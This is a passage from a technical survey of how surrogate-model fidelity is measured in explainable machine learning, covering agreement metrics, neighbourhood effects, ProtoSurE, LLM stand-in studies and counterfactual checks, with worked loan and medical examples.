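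Recent papers use equally varied measures. *Making Sense of LLM Decisions* (Wei, Fazli and Zhu, 2026) counts matching labels. *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* (Bouyahia and Kalogeratos, 2026) replaces LIME's weighted sum with a tree that has gradual splits, and reports R². *Beyond Linear Surrogates* (Shrestha, Dubey and Liu, 2025) replaces LIME's weighted sum with a sum of bent lines, and reports the root-mean-square error (RMSE) of the probabilities. For classifiers, Seppäläinen and colleagues use the squared Hellinger distance, which is half the sum of (√p − √q)² over the classes. It is 0 for identical probabilities and at most 1. *Petal-X* (Rojo, Lamqaddam and colleagues, 2024) builds a simple surrogate for SCORE2, a European formula that estimates a person's ten-year risk of cardiovascular disease, and uses Spearman's rank correlation.

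The last two columns of the table apply each measure to surrogates A and B from the loan example.

| Paper | What it calls fidelity | Inputs in the paper | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wei and colleagues | Matching labels | Texts from four data sets | 70% | 100% |
| Poyiadzi and colleagues | Matching labels, also for each class | Mostly artificial neighbours | 70% | 100% |
| Bouyahia and Kalogeratos | R² | Artificial neighbours | .99 | .36 |
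| Shrestha and colleagues | RMSE of probabilities (lower is better) | 50,000 artificial neighbours | .031 | .212 |
| Seppäläinen and colleagues | Squared Hellinger distance (lower is better) | Mainly test data | .0005 | .032 |
| Rojo and colleagues | Rank correlation | The patients used for fitting | .95 | .80 |

B scores higher only when the measure is matching labels. Rank correlation is the furthest from decision agreement, because it ignores the level of the probabilities. A surrogate that halved all the bank's probabilities would have a rank correlation of 1, but at a threshold of .5 it would refuse all ten applicants.

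Rojo and colleagues usefully compared the new surrogate with an existing one, the colour-coded charts that doctors already use to approximate SCORE2. On the same patients and by the same measure, the new surrogate scored .969 for men and .964 for women, and the charts scored .947 and .949. The new surrogate had the advantage of being fitted to those patients, but with four coefficients for each sex it had little room to overfit.

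### Test inputs that a method generates itself

Two papers that use the same measure may still test on different inputs. Local methods usually generate their own neighbours, and the size of the neighbourhood can change a score more than the choice of method does. Shrestha and colleagues compared their method, HF-LIME, with LIME and LEMON at different kernel widths, which set how far the neighbourhood extends. LEMON is a variant of LIME that samples only from a ball around the input. The table gives the RMSE for a naive Bayes classifier of wines.

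| Kernel width | LIME | LEMON | HF-LIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | .009 | .003 | .003 |
| 0.5 | .103 | .071 | .065 |
| 1.0 | .258 | .224 | .188 |
| 4.0 | .848 | .282 | .226 |

HF-LIME is the best or joint best in every row. But if one paper reported LIME at a width of 0.1 and another reported HF-LIME at 4.0, LIME would appear to be 25 times more accurate. LIME's RMSE of .848 is also worse than always predicting .5, which could never give an RMSE above .5 because every probability is within .5 of that value.

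R² can get worse as RMSE improves. Suppose the black box's probabilities have a standard deviation of .01 in a narrow neighbourhood and .30 in a wide one, and a surrogate has an RMSE of .009 in the narrow neighbourhood and .10 in the wide one. The surrogate is much better in the narrow neighbourhood by RMSE, but its R² is .19 there and .89 in the wide one.

The choice of sampler can also favour one method. Shrestha and colleagues drew their test points from a ball around the input, as LEMON and HF-LIME do in training. LIME's training points are spread over the whole feature space, so few of them may lie in that ball. Averaged over all experiments, HF-LIME's RMSE was 64.8% lower than LIME's and 32% lower than LEMON's. The comparison with LEMON is cleaner because the two methods share a sampler and differ only in the surrogate they fit.

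A surrogate should at least be tested on points that were not used to fit it. Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022) note in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?* that, to their knowledge, LIME implementations do not split the generated neighbours into training and test sets, so the surrogate may overfit a small sample.

### Why no method wins in every neighbourhood

Han and colleagues also show that the choice of neighbourhood matters. They prove that eight popular explanation methods all fit a linear model to the black box near an input, but differ in how they define "near" and in the error they minimise. LIME and KernelSHAP, a version of SHAP, switch off random sets of features. SmoothGrad adds random noise to the features and averages the black box's gradients, which are its rates of change. Integrated Gradients follows a straight line from an all-zero input to the real one.

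They then prove what they call a no free lunch theorem. Each admissible surrogate has a largest error over all possible inputs. Let d be the smallest of these worst-case errors. However well a surrogate fits its own neighbourhood, some other neighbourhood contains an input where its error is at least d. This is because, by the definition of d, every surrogate has an error of at least d at some input, and one can build a neighbourhood that includes that input.

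If error means a mismatched decision, d is 1 unless some admissible surrogate matches the black box everywhere. The theorem then reduces to the fact that an imperfect surrogate is wrong somewhere. That fact alone doesn't rule out one surrogate beating another in every neighbourhood. If one surrogate's errors are a subset of another's, the first can never do worse than the second.

Rankings, by contrast, reverse because each method optimises for its own neighbourhood. If two methods choose from the same set of surrogates and minimise the same error measure, then in each method's neighbourhood its own surrogate does at least as well as the other's, because it has the lowest error there of any surrogate in the set.

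Suppose a subsidised loan scheme accepts people who earn between £30,000 and £80,000, and a surrogate may use only one income limit. A method that samples incomes from £20,000 to £60,000 produces the rule "accept from £30,000". A method that samples incomes from £60,000 to £100,000 produces "accept up to £80,000". The first rule agrees with the scheme on 100% of incomes in the lower range and 50% in the upper range. The second agrees on 75% and 100%, so which method scores higher depends on the range used for the test.

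Han and colleagues found the same reversal in an experiment. They trained a neural network to predict life expectancy from national statistics, then used seven of the methods to rank the features behind 100 predictions. To test each ranking, they altered its lowest-ranked features and measured how much the prediction changed. With a good ranking, it should change very little. When they set those features to zero, LIME, KernelSHAP, Integrated Gradients and two similar methods did best. When they added random noise instead, SmoothGrad and plain gradients did best. Other data sets and models gave consistent results. In each test, the methods that did best were those whose own neighbourhoods use the same kind of change as the test.

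### Attributions make no decisions

SHAP and Integrated Gradients return a score for each feature rather than a decision. Researchers usually test these attributions by removing the features with the highest or lowest scores and measuring how the black box's output changes. Dembinsky and colleagues count 75 publications that propose tests of this kind, more than twice as many as propose comparing outputs. These tests don't produce a surrogate's decision g(x), so they can't measure decision agreement.

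Attributions have to be turned into a surrogate before they can be included in the comparison. Seppäläinen and colleagues treat attributions as local linear models because their method needs explanations that can make predictions for unseen inputs. The choices made in this conversion can affect the comparison more than the attributions do.

Decision agreement depends partly on the surrogate's constant. Han and colleagues point out that matching gradients determines a linear surrogate's weights but not its constant, and suggest using the black box's output at zero. Suppose a bank scores applicants by x² − 4, where x is income in tens of thousands of pounds, and approves anyone who scores at least 0, which means an income of £20,000 or more. For an applicant who earns £30,000, the gradient is 6, so their suggestion gives the surrogate 6x − 4, which approves anyone above about £6,700. If the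 surrogate instead has to match the bank's score for that applicant, it becomes 6x − 13, which approves anyone above about £21,700. Over incomes from zero to £40,000, the first surrogate agrees with the bank on 67% of cases and the second on 96%, although both give the same attribution.

The evaluator must also choose how to read the attributions. Some methods, such as Gradient × Input, return each weight multiplied by the feature's value. If the bank's score is 2 × income − 3 × debt, an applicant with an income of 4 and a debt of 1 gets attributions of 8 and −3. An evaluator who uses these as weights for someone with an income of 2 and a debt of 3 gets a score of 7 and an approval, while the bank's score is −5. Multiplying each attribution by the ratio of the new value to the old one gives the correct score, 8 × 2/4 − 3 × 3/1 = −5. Low agreement may therefore result from the evaluator misreading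 the attributions.

### Size, coverage and fallbacks

A more complex surrogate can usually agree with the black box more often. Poyiadzi and colleagues describe a three-way trade-off between complexity, fidelity and coverage (the size of the region the surrogate describes). In one toy problem, a decision tree with seven leaves matched the black box on 92% of a grid over the whole data range. They argue that in a well-chosen smaller region, a tree of that size could match at least as much, or a smaller tree could match 92%. They saw the same pattern on diabetes data, using logistic regressions with a penalty that favored fewer features. As the region shrank, agreement tended to rise and the surrogates needed fewer features.

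An agreement rate is therefore hard to judge without the other two numbers. Poyiadzi and colleagues suggest fixing some of them, for instance by asking for the most faithful linear model with at most k features over a region of a given size. HF-LIME, for example, can fit curves and combine features, so some of its advantage over LEMON is the ordinary benefit of a more flexible model. The tree that Bouyahia and Kalogeratos use has the same benefit over a weighted sum.

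Seppäläinen and colleagues handle size better, by plotting the loss against the number of local surrogates they keep. In their main examples, about five surrogates did nearly as well as 500, or better. They also plotted a single linear model as a baseline, which revealed that on census data about income, the single model had a lower loss on test inputs than the full collections of local linear models. This may partly reflect how they handled new inputs, giving each one the surrogate of its nearest training example.

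Surrogate sizes are hard to compare unless the surrogates are of the same kind, because researchers count leaves, rules, conditions or non-zero weights, and there is no way to convert one count into another. Dembinsky and colleagues mention file size as a measure that works for any explanation, but a small file is not necessarily easy to read.

"Coverage" is as ambiguous as "fidelity". Poyiadzi and colleagues use it for the size of a region, Seppäläinen and colleagues for the share of inputs with a small enough loss, and Dembinsky and colleagues for the share of inputs that get a valid explanation. The last meaning matters because a method that gives no explanation for the hard cases will score well on the rest. If a method explains 80% of inputs and agrees with the black box on 95% of those, it has reproduced 76% of the decisions.

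Fallbacks like ILLUME's also hide failures by forcing agreement to 100%, so a comparison should report how often each method needed one. Dembinsky and colleagues raise the related concern that an evaluation score may stop being a reliable measure of quality when methods optimise it.

### ProtoSurE

ProtoSurE, introduced by Wei and colleagues, is a good test case because its main result is a decision agreement. It explains large language models (LLMs) that sort texts into classes, such as positive and negative hotel reviews. Its surrogate splits a text into sentences, encodes each one as a list of numbers, and compares it with a set of prototypes. Prototypes are points in the same space, and readers can interpret each one through the closest training sentence. Each prototype has a weight for each class, and a sentence's contribution to a class is its similarity to the prototype times that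 weight.

In the paper's example, the sentence "The room was spotless and the bed was extremely comfortable" has a similarity of .92 to a prototype about cleanliness, whose weight for "positive" is .95. Multiplying the two adds .87 to the positive score. Sentences about the staff and the breakfast add .70 and .45, which brings the positive total to 2.02, compared with .45 for "negative".

Wei and colleagues trained their surrogate, ProtoSurE, on the LLMs' labels rather than the true ones. They report that it gave the same label as the LLM on 89.6% of texts on average across four open LLMs and four data sets. In their main results table, which covers three of the LLMs, agreement ranges from 70.2% to 98.6%. ProtoSurE also needs few examples. On hotel reviews, it matched one LLM on 96.5% of texts after training on 128 examples, and on 98.4% after training on 1,024.

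The paper compares ProtoSurE with SHAP, Integrated Gradients, Occlusion and DeepLIFT, but none of these four has an agreement rate to compare with ProtoSurE's 89.6%. They produce attributions, so the paper compares the methods on six other scores, mostly based on removing or adding sentences. Two of these scores involve the LLM's decisions. Removing the sentence that ProtoSurE ranked highest changed the decision in 16.5% of texts, compared with 13.2% for Integrated Gradients, the best of the four. When sentences were removed in order of importance, the decision changed after 70.0% of the sentences were removed using ProtoSurE's ranking and 72.2% using Integrated Gradients'.

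These comparisons are fair in that every method ranks the sentences of the same texts for the same LLM, but they are less fair in other respects. The baselines score individual tokens, which Wei and colleagues had to combine into sentence scores, whereas ProtoSurE works with sentences from the start. ProtoSurE also takes as input token attributions computed from the LLM by a method called relevancy maps. That method is not among the baselines, so the results don't show how much ProtoSurE improves on the attributions it starts from.

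The only like-for-like comparisons of agreement are between versions of ProtoSurE. Leaving out the token attributions lowered agreement by 0.6 to 0.8 percentage points, and keeping the prototypes fixed during training lowered it by about one point. The best and worst of five sentence encoders differed by 0.7 points. Since these changes had little effect, an ordinary classifier trained on the same sentence encodings might agree with the LLM nearly as often. Wei and colleagues don't report results for such a classifier, or for a copy of ProtoSurE trained on the true labels.

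The surrogate's size is an issue here too. Wei and colleagues choose the number of prototypes from a range of 10 to 4,000, and more prototypes generally improved the scores. The hotel example shows one prototype per sentence, although each sentence also has some similarity to all the other prototypes. The 89.6% agreement is for the full surrogate, and the shortened version that a person reads may agree less often.

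### A protocol for fair comparison

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) offers a way to organise these requirements. The title refers to a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner, and a standard analysis found activity that seemed to respond to emotions. The paper argues that AI explanations need similar protection against false findings. It treats an explanation as a surrogate that answers questions about a system, and defines an explanation task by three choices:

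- the questions, and how often each one comes up;
- the explanations that are admissible;
- the measure of error between the surrogate's answer and the true one.

A surrogate's quality is measured by its average error over a set of questions. For decision agreement, each question is "what does the black box decide for input x?", and the average error is the share of inputs on which the surrogate decides differently. The admissible explanations might be all decision trees with at most eight leaves.

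Two papers' scores are comparable only if the black box and all three choices are the same. The question changes with the kernel width in HF-LIME's results, the admissible explanations differ between HF-LIME and LEMON, and the error differs between the rows of the first table.

The paper also recommends reporting the residual risk, which is the lowest average error that any admissible explanation can reach. Suppose a method's eight-leaf tree disagrees with the black box on 7% of inputs. If the best possible eight-leaf tree disagrees on 6%, a better algorithm could reduce the disagreement by only one percentage point, and further improvement would require a larger tree. If the best tree disagrees on 1%, most of the disagreement comes from the algorithm's failure to find a better tree of the same size.

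Its other main recommendation is to run the same analysis where there is nothing to find, for example on a network with random weights. This test needs adapting for decision agreement, because a surrogate that imitates a random network well is still a good surrogate. Shuffling the black box's decisions among the training inputs is more informative. A surrogate trained on shuffled decisions can learn little beyond the class proportions, so its agreement shows how much agreement comes from unequal classes. If the surrogate trained on the real decisions has higher agreement than all 20 surrogates trained on shuffled ones, the p-value is 1/21, or just under .05.

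A fair comparison of methods by decision agreement could then follow these steps:

1. **Questions.** Fix the black box, its threshold and the test inputs before fitting anything. Use inputs that no method generated for itself. For local methods, test every method in several neighbourhoods, including those its rivals prefer.
2. **Admissible explanations.** Give all methods the same size limit, or plot agreement against size. Score the explanation that people will read, not a longer one behind it.
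3. **Error.** Count matching decisions for each class, and report a probability error separately. Write down in advance how attributions become decisions.
4. **Missing and corrected explanations.** Count an input without an explanation as a mismatch, and switch off fallbacks.
5. **Baselines.** Include a surrogate trained on shuffled decisions, the same surrogate trained on true labels where they exist, and the simplest model of the permitted size.
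6. **Uncertainty.** Compare methods on the same inputs, and give an interval for the difference between them.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* concedes that its framework can't stop researchers from choosing a task on which their favourite method wins. It only asks them to disclose the choice. Most of the steps also take little effort. For ProtoSurE, the LLM's labels for the test texts already exist, and a logistic regression on the same sentence encodings would take little time to train. Researchers could add LIME to the comparison by switching whole sentences on and off and having every method predict the LLM's label for the same shortened texts.

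## When the same decisions are reached for different reasons

A surrogate can match a black box on every available input and still give the wrong reason for each decision. Suppose a bank's black box approves everyone who earns at least £30,000 and ignores savings. Among the bank's past applicants, everyone who earns that much also has at least £5,000 in savings, and nobody else does. A surrogate that ignores income and approves everyone with at least £5,000 in savings then agrees with the black box on every past applicant.

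| Earns £30,000 or more | Has saved £5,000 or more | Share of past applicants | Black box | Surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | 60% | approve | approve |
| no | no | 40% | refuse | refuse |
| yes | no | 0% | approve | refuse |
| no | yes | 0% | refuse | approve |

The models give opposite decisions when an applicant has a high income but low savings, or the reverse. The black box approves a newly qualified doctor with a good salary and no savings, but the surrogate refuses. If someone with a low income reads the surrogate, saves £5,000 and applies again, the black box will still refuse them.

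More data from the same population would not reveal that the surrogate and the black box reach the same decisions for different reasons, and neither would a different score. Cohen's kappa is 1, and if the black box gives a probability of .9 to everyone it approves and .1 to everyone else, a surrogate can reproduce those probabilities from savings alone with a mean absolute error of zero. Simplified networks also failed on shifted data, but here the explanation is already wrong for the past applicants, even though the surrogate matches the black box's decisions about them.

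Trained networks can behave like this too. In *Good Teachers Explain*, Parchami-Araghi, Böhle and colleagues (2024) trained student networks to match the probabilities given by a teacher that tells land birds from water birds. In the training photographs, every land bird had land behind it and every water bird had water. The teacher had learned to rely mainly on the bird. The students did well on ordinary test photographs. On photographs with the backgrounds swapped, four kinds of student agreed with the teacher only 55.5% to 59.0% of the time, when coin flips would give 50%, and were right only 20.5% to 27.5% of the time. Accuracy so far below 50% suggests that they were mostly classifying the background.

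### Rudin's objection

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, objects to calling surrogate models explanations. Even a surrogate that performs almost identically to the black box may use completely different features, so it may not describe what the black box computes. A surrogate with high agreement can therefore mislead people about whether the black box relies on a sensitive attribute such as race. Rudin suggests calling surrogates "summaries of predictions" and argues for using models that people can read, instead of black boxes, for high-stakes decisions.

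One reply is that a surrogate only has to predict behaviour. In *Visual Exploration of Machine Learning Model Behavior with Hierarchical Surrogate Rule Sets*, Yuan, Barr and colleagues (2022) use rules to describe how a classifier decides, but stress that the surrogate is distinct from the black box. On this view, readers should not assume that the rules are the black box's internal steps.

This reply works for internal steps. One program may double a number and another add it to itself, and the difference does not matter to a user who needs only the result. But the features a decision depends on affect a model's behaviour. If the surrogate's decisions depend on savings and the black box's do not, then for some applicant a change in savings alone reverses the surrogate's decision but not the black box's. The two models must therefore disagree either before or after the change. So two models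 that agree on every possible input depend on the same features. The savings surrogate passes its test only because the test includes no applicants from the last two rows of the table.

In *Measurable Counterfactual Local Explanations for Any Classifier*, White and d'Avila Garcez (2019) follow the philosopher James Woodward in holding that an explanation should let us answer questions about what would have happened if things had been different. We can answer these questions without knowing the black box's internals, but relying on the savings surrogate gives wrong answers.

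Yuan and colleagues also want more than prediction on typical inputs. They are partly motivated by the danger that models will make decisions for the wrong reasons in areas such as health care and law enforcement. Agreement on typical inputs does little to protect against this, because right and wrong reasons may lead to the same decisions on those inputs.

### Eleven language models

Outsiders cannot inspect closed language models, so researchers often study an open model and hope that their findings hold for a closed one. In *Surrogate Fidelity*, Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026) tested how well one model can stand in for another by comparing eleven models from the Llama, Qwen, GPT and Gemini families. They did not train any of these models to imitate another, so "surrogate" here means an independent model studied in another's place.

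Their main test used BoolQ, a set of passages with true-or-false questions. For each of 3,270 prompts, they calculated each model's log-odds of answering "true" rather than "false". They then deleted one sentence of the prompt at a time and recorded how much the log-odds changed. For each pair of models,

prediction fidelity = r² between their log-odds on the full prompts,

attribution fidelity = r² between their changes in log-odds after the deletions,

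where r² is the squared correlation. If two models have high prediction fidelity and low attribution fidelity, they give similar answers but respond differently when the same text disappears.

Across the 55 pairs of models, the median prediction fidelity was .718 and the median attribution fidelity was .451. When Chlenski and colleagues deleted single words instead of sentences, the medians were .719 and .168. They conclude that models that give the same answer often do so for different reasons.

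However, a further analysis in the paper shows that these two scores are not directly comparable. The table lists the medians for sentence deletions on different subsets of the prompts.

| Prompts | Prediction fidelity | Attribution fidelity | Pairs with higher prediction fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | .718 | .451 | 55 of 55 |
| Correct answer is "true" | .498 | .428 | 52 of 55 |
| Correct answer is "false" | .407 | .429 | 19 of 55 |
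| Both models right | .883 | .586 | 55 of 55 |
| Both right, answer "true" | .214 | .559 | 3 of 55 |
| Both right, answer "false" | .197 | .508 | 2 of 55 |

The gap almost disappears among prompts with the same correct answer, and it reverses among those that both models also get right. When the "true" and "false" prompts that both models get right are pooled, prediction fidelity is again much higher.

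When prompts with different answers are pooled, two models' log-odds can correlate strongly just because both models tend to answer correctly. Suppose two models' log-odds average +5 on prompts whose answer is "true" and −5 on prompts whose answer is "false", with half the prompts of each kind. Around those averages, each model's log-odds vary with a standard deviation of 2, independently of the other model's. Among prompts with the same answer, r² is 0. Over all prompts, the correlation is 25/(25 + 4) = .86, so r² is .74.

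A score computed from probabilities can therefore mostly reflect agreement on decisions, even though its formula contains no threshold. This agreement does not raise scores computed from deletion effects in the same way. A model's log-odds may be ten points higher on "true" prompts than on "false" ones, but that difference is present both before and after a deletion, so subtracting to get the deletion's effect removes it.

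The reversal also needs careful interpretation because the comparison includes only prompts that have the same correct answer and that both models get right. Each model's log-odds therefore stay on one side of zero. This narrower range usually lowers r², so a median of about .2 may understate how similar the models' confidence is. Chlenski and colleagues present this comparison as a diagnostic alongside the pooled results.

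An attribution fidelity of .451 is modest in itself, though. The researchers reran the models and found that random variation between runs would still allow every pair to score at least .913. They also shuffled one model's deletion effects among sentences with the same position and role in prompts with the same answers. The shuffled score was .175, mostly because deleting the question pushes both models away from their answers. For sentences from the passage alone, the real score was .404 and the shuffled score was .017, so most pairs do share some response to what the passage says.

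Despite the gap, prediction fidelity is useful for choosing a stand-in, because pairs with higher prediction fidelity nearly always had higher attribution fidelity (rank correlation .94). A researcher could use it to pick the best available open model, but not to judge whether that model is good enough.

How well a surrogate explains another model varies from prompt to prompt. Chlenski and colleagues used Qwen 2.5-14B to predict which sentence of a passage mattered most to GPT-4o. They ranked the prompts by how strongly a single sentence supported Qwen's answer. In the top third, the same sentence mattered most to both models 82% of the time, compared with 47% in the rest. Choosing at random would succeed 29% of the time in the top third, and choosing the sentence that shares the most words with the question would succeed 63% of the time. Ranking prompts by Qwen's confidence did not help,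 since a model can be confident without relying on any one sentence.

The method did worst on errors that Qwen did not share. When a closed model was wrong and Qwen was right, the two models had the same top sentence on only 40% to 49% of the top third of prompts. Someone investigating a closed model's mistakes would learn little from an open model that doesn't make them.

Similar internals were not reliable evidence of similar reasons either. The open models' attention focused on much the same sentences, with a median r² of .904, but one model's attention accounted for only .2% of the variation in another's deletion effects. This rose to about 20% when the researchers ignored the direction of each effect.

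None of these figures estimates how often a fitted surrogate uses the wrong features. A surrogate fitted to a black box's answers on whole texts might do better or worse than an independent model. LIME would have an advantage on this kind of test because it fits its surrogate to the black box's responses to deletions.

### Comparing the attributions of both models

Researchers can check whether two models reach the same decisions for different reasons by explaining both with the same method and comparing the results. *A Unified Approach to Extract Interpretable Rules from Tree Ensembles* (2024) uses "external fidelity" for agreement between the models' predictions and "internal fidelity" for similarity between their reasons. Internal fidelity is usually measured by comparing how the models rank the features, and the paper describes it as notably hard to assess.

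*Model-Agnostic Interpretability with Shapley Values* (Messalas, Kanellopoulos and Makris, 2019) gives an early version, Top j Similarity, which compares two explanations made with Shapley values, the method behind SHAP. Dembinsky and colleagues describe the approach as listing each model's most important features for the same input, then averaging the overlap between the lists over many inputs. In the bank example, the top feature is income for the black box and savings for the surrogate, so the overlap is zero even though the two models agree on every decision.

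That result depends on how SHAP treats missing features. For example, an applicant might have a high income and high savings. Both models approve the applicant, which is a decision of 1. The average decision is .6, so SHAP divides the difference of .4 between the two features. To measure the effect of one feature, it has to fill in a value for the other.

| How SHAP fills in the missing feature | Black box: income | Black box: savings | Surrogate: income | Surrogate: savings |
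|---|---|---|---|---|
| With values from random applicants | .4 | 0 | 0 | .4 |
| With values typical of applicants who share the known feature | .2 | .2 | .2 | .2 |

If the attribution method fills in missing features with values typical of similar applicants, knowing either income or savings reveals the other. The two models then get identical attributions, and the check passes a surrogate that uses the wrong feature. The check works if the method uses values from random applicants, because this creates applicants with high income and low savings, or the reverse, whom the original test left out.

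An evaluator who can query the black box on such people can also count how often the decisions match. If incomes and savings are drawn independently from the past applicants, 48% of the resulting people have high income or high savings but not both. Agreement then falls from 100% to 52%, the level expected by chance, so kappa falls to 0.

Overlap scores need a baseline too. With ten features, two random lists of five share half their entries on average. Overlap also ignores direction, so two models can share a top feature that counts for approval in one and against it in the other. Amparore and colleagues ran the attribution methods LIME and SHAP 50 times on the same inputs and found that each method sometimes selected different features from one run to the next. The overlap between two models should therefore be compared with the overlap between two runs on one model.

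Sometimes evaluators can't explain the original model directly. *Surrogate Modeling and Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Complex Systems* (2025) covers surrogates for simulators, where the ideal check would be to compute SHAP values on the simulator itself. The paper instead compares how different models rank the features. It notes that surrogates of different kinds can be equally accurate while relying on completely different features. When that happens, at least some of them must be misleading about the black box. Agreement among surrogates is less conclusive, because they could all have picked the same wrong feature. ILLUME's ground-truth tests likewise showed that an agreement rate is a poor guide to whether feature weights are correct.

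Developers can also train for internal fidelity. Parchami-Araghi and colleagues rewarded students for highlighting the same parts of an image as the teacher, as well as for matching its probabilities. On the birds with swapped backgrounds, agreement rose to between 64.4% and 68.7%. On ImageNet, the added reward raised agreement from 55.5% to 61.7% when the student had 50 training images per class, but only from 81.2% to 81.6% with the full training set. Matching explanations therefore helps most when a student could imitate the teacher on the training data in several different ways. The method needs explanations of the teacher, and someone who can only query a black box may not be able to produce them. The owner could supply them, since explanations computed once in advance also improved agreement.

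### Comparing counterfactuals

The other check is to compare what would change each model's decision. In the bank example, the black box would approve a refused applicant if their income were £30,000, whereas the surrogate would approve them if their savings were £5,000. No change in savings alone would change the black box's decision.

White and d'Avila Garcez built this comparison into a method called CLEAR. For each feature, CLEAR changes the value step by step, holding the other features fixed, until the black box's decision changes. It then calculates the value at which the surrogate's decision would change. The distance between the two values is the surrogate's error for that feature.

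In one of their examples, a neural network gives a patient a .72 probability of diabetes. The table shows the values at which the patient's classification would change, in standardised units, where 0 is the average.

| Feature | Patient's value | Black box switches at | Surrogate switches at |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glucose | 0.24 | −1.08 | −0.72 |
| Body mass index | 0.65 | −0.89 | −0.73 |
| Age | 0.36 | −0.92 | −0.74 |

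The surrogate identifies the right features and the right directions of change, but it underestimates the size of the change each time. It estimates that glucose has to fall by 0.96 units, while the black box requires a fall of 1.32, so a patient who achieved only the smaller fall would still be classified as diabetic. CLEAR's error score treats overestimates as equally bad, although a patient who achieved an overestimated change would get the new classification.

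CLEAR can also add the black box's switching points to the surrogate's training data. Across five case studies, its surrogates scored more than 40% higher on average than LIME's on this kind of fidelity. The comparison favours CLEAR, because LIME does not aim to locate these points.

LEAF, the toolkit by Amparore and colleagues, computes its prescriptivity score by testing the surrogate's counterfactual on the black box. Dembinsky and colleagues describe LEAF as comparing counterfactuals from both models, but the score uses only the surrogate's. This takes less computation than also searching for the black box's own switching point, but it can miss an easier way to change the black box's decision. If the surrogate's counterfactual changes three features when a small change to one would have been enough, it still passes.

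### Faithful surrogates that miss what the black box adds

A surrogate can also leave out what makes the black box better than a simple model. *Faithful to What?* shows this with another regression network, which predicts medical insurance costs. A linear surrogate matched the network's predictions with an R² of .92. The table shows how well each model predicted the true costs.

| Model | R² for true costs |
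|---|---|
| Neural network | .87 |
| Linear model trained on the true costs | .78 |
| Linear surrogate trained on the network's predictions | .67 |

The network's advantage over the linear model is .09. Given enough data, no linear surrogate could capture that advantage, because linear regression on the true costs already gives the best linear predictions. The advantage must come from curved relationships and interactions between features. A linear surrogate can still score .92 without these, but it can't show why the network beats a linear model.

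The surrogate did worse than this argument requires. If its departures from the network had been unrelated to the network's errors, it would have scored about .8 on the true costs. A score of .67 means that the surrogate tended to exaggerate those errors, predicting even lower where the network was too low and even higher where it was too high. This is one data set, and the pattern may be uncommon.

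A surrogate can reproduce most of a black box's decisions but none of its accuracy advantage over a simple model. If the black box is right on 90% of inputs and the surrogate agrees with it on 95%, the surrogate may be right on only 85%, because every disagreement could fall on an input that the black box gets right. If a simple model trained on the true labels also reaches 85%, the surrogate is no more accurate than that model.

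In the same paper's California house-price experiment, the relation between fidelity and accuracy changed with the data. The network and its linear surrogate were both trained only on areas in the middle 80% of incomes, and the surrogate's fidelity to the network was about the same in the richest tenth of areas as in the middle ones. The surrogate's error in predicting prices was 38% larger than the network's in the middle areas but 9% smaller in the richest areas, where the network predicted prices much less accurately than it did in the middle areas.
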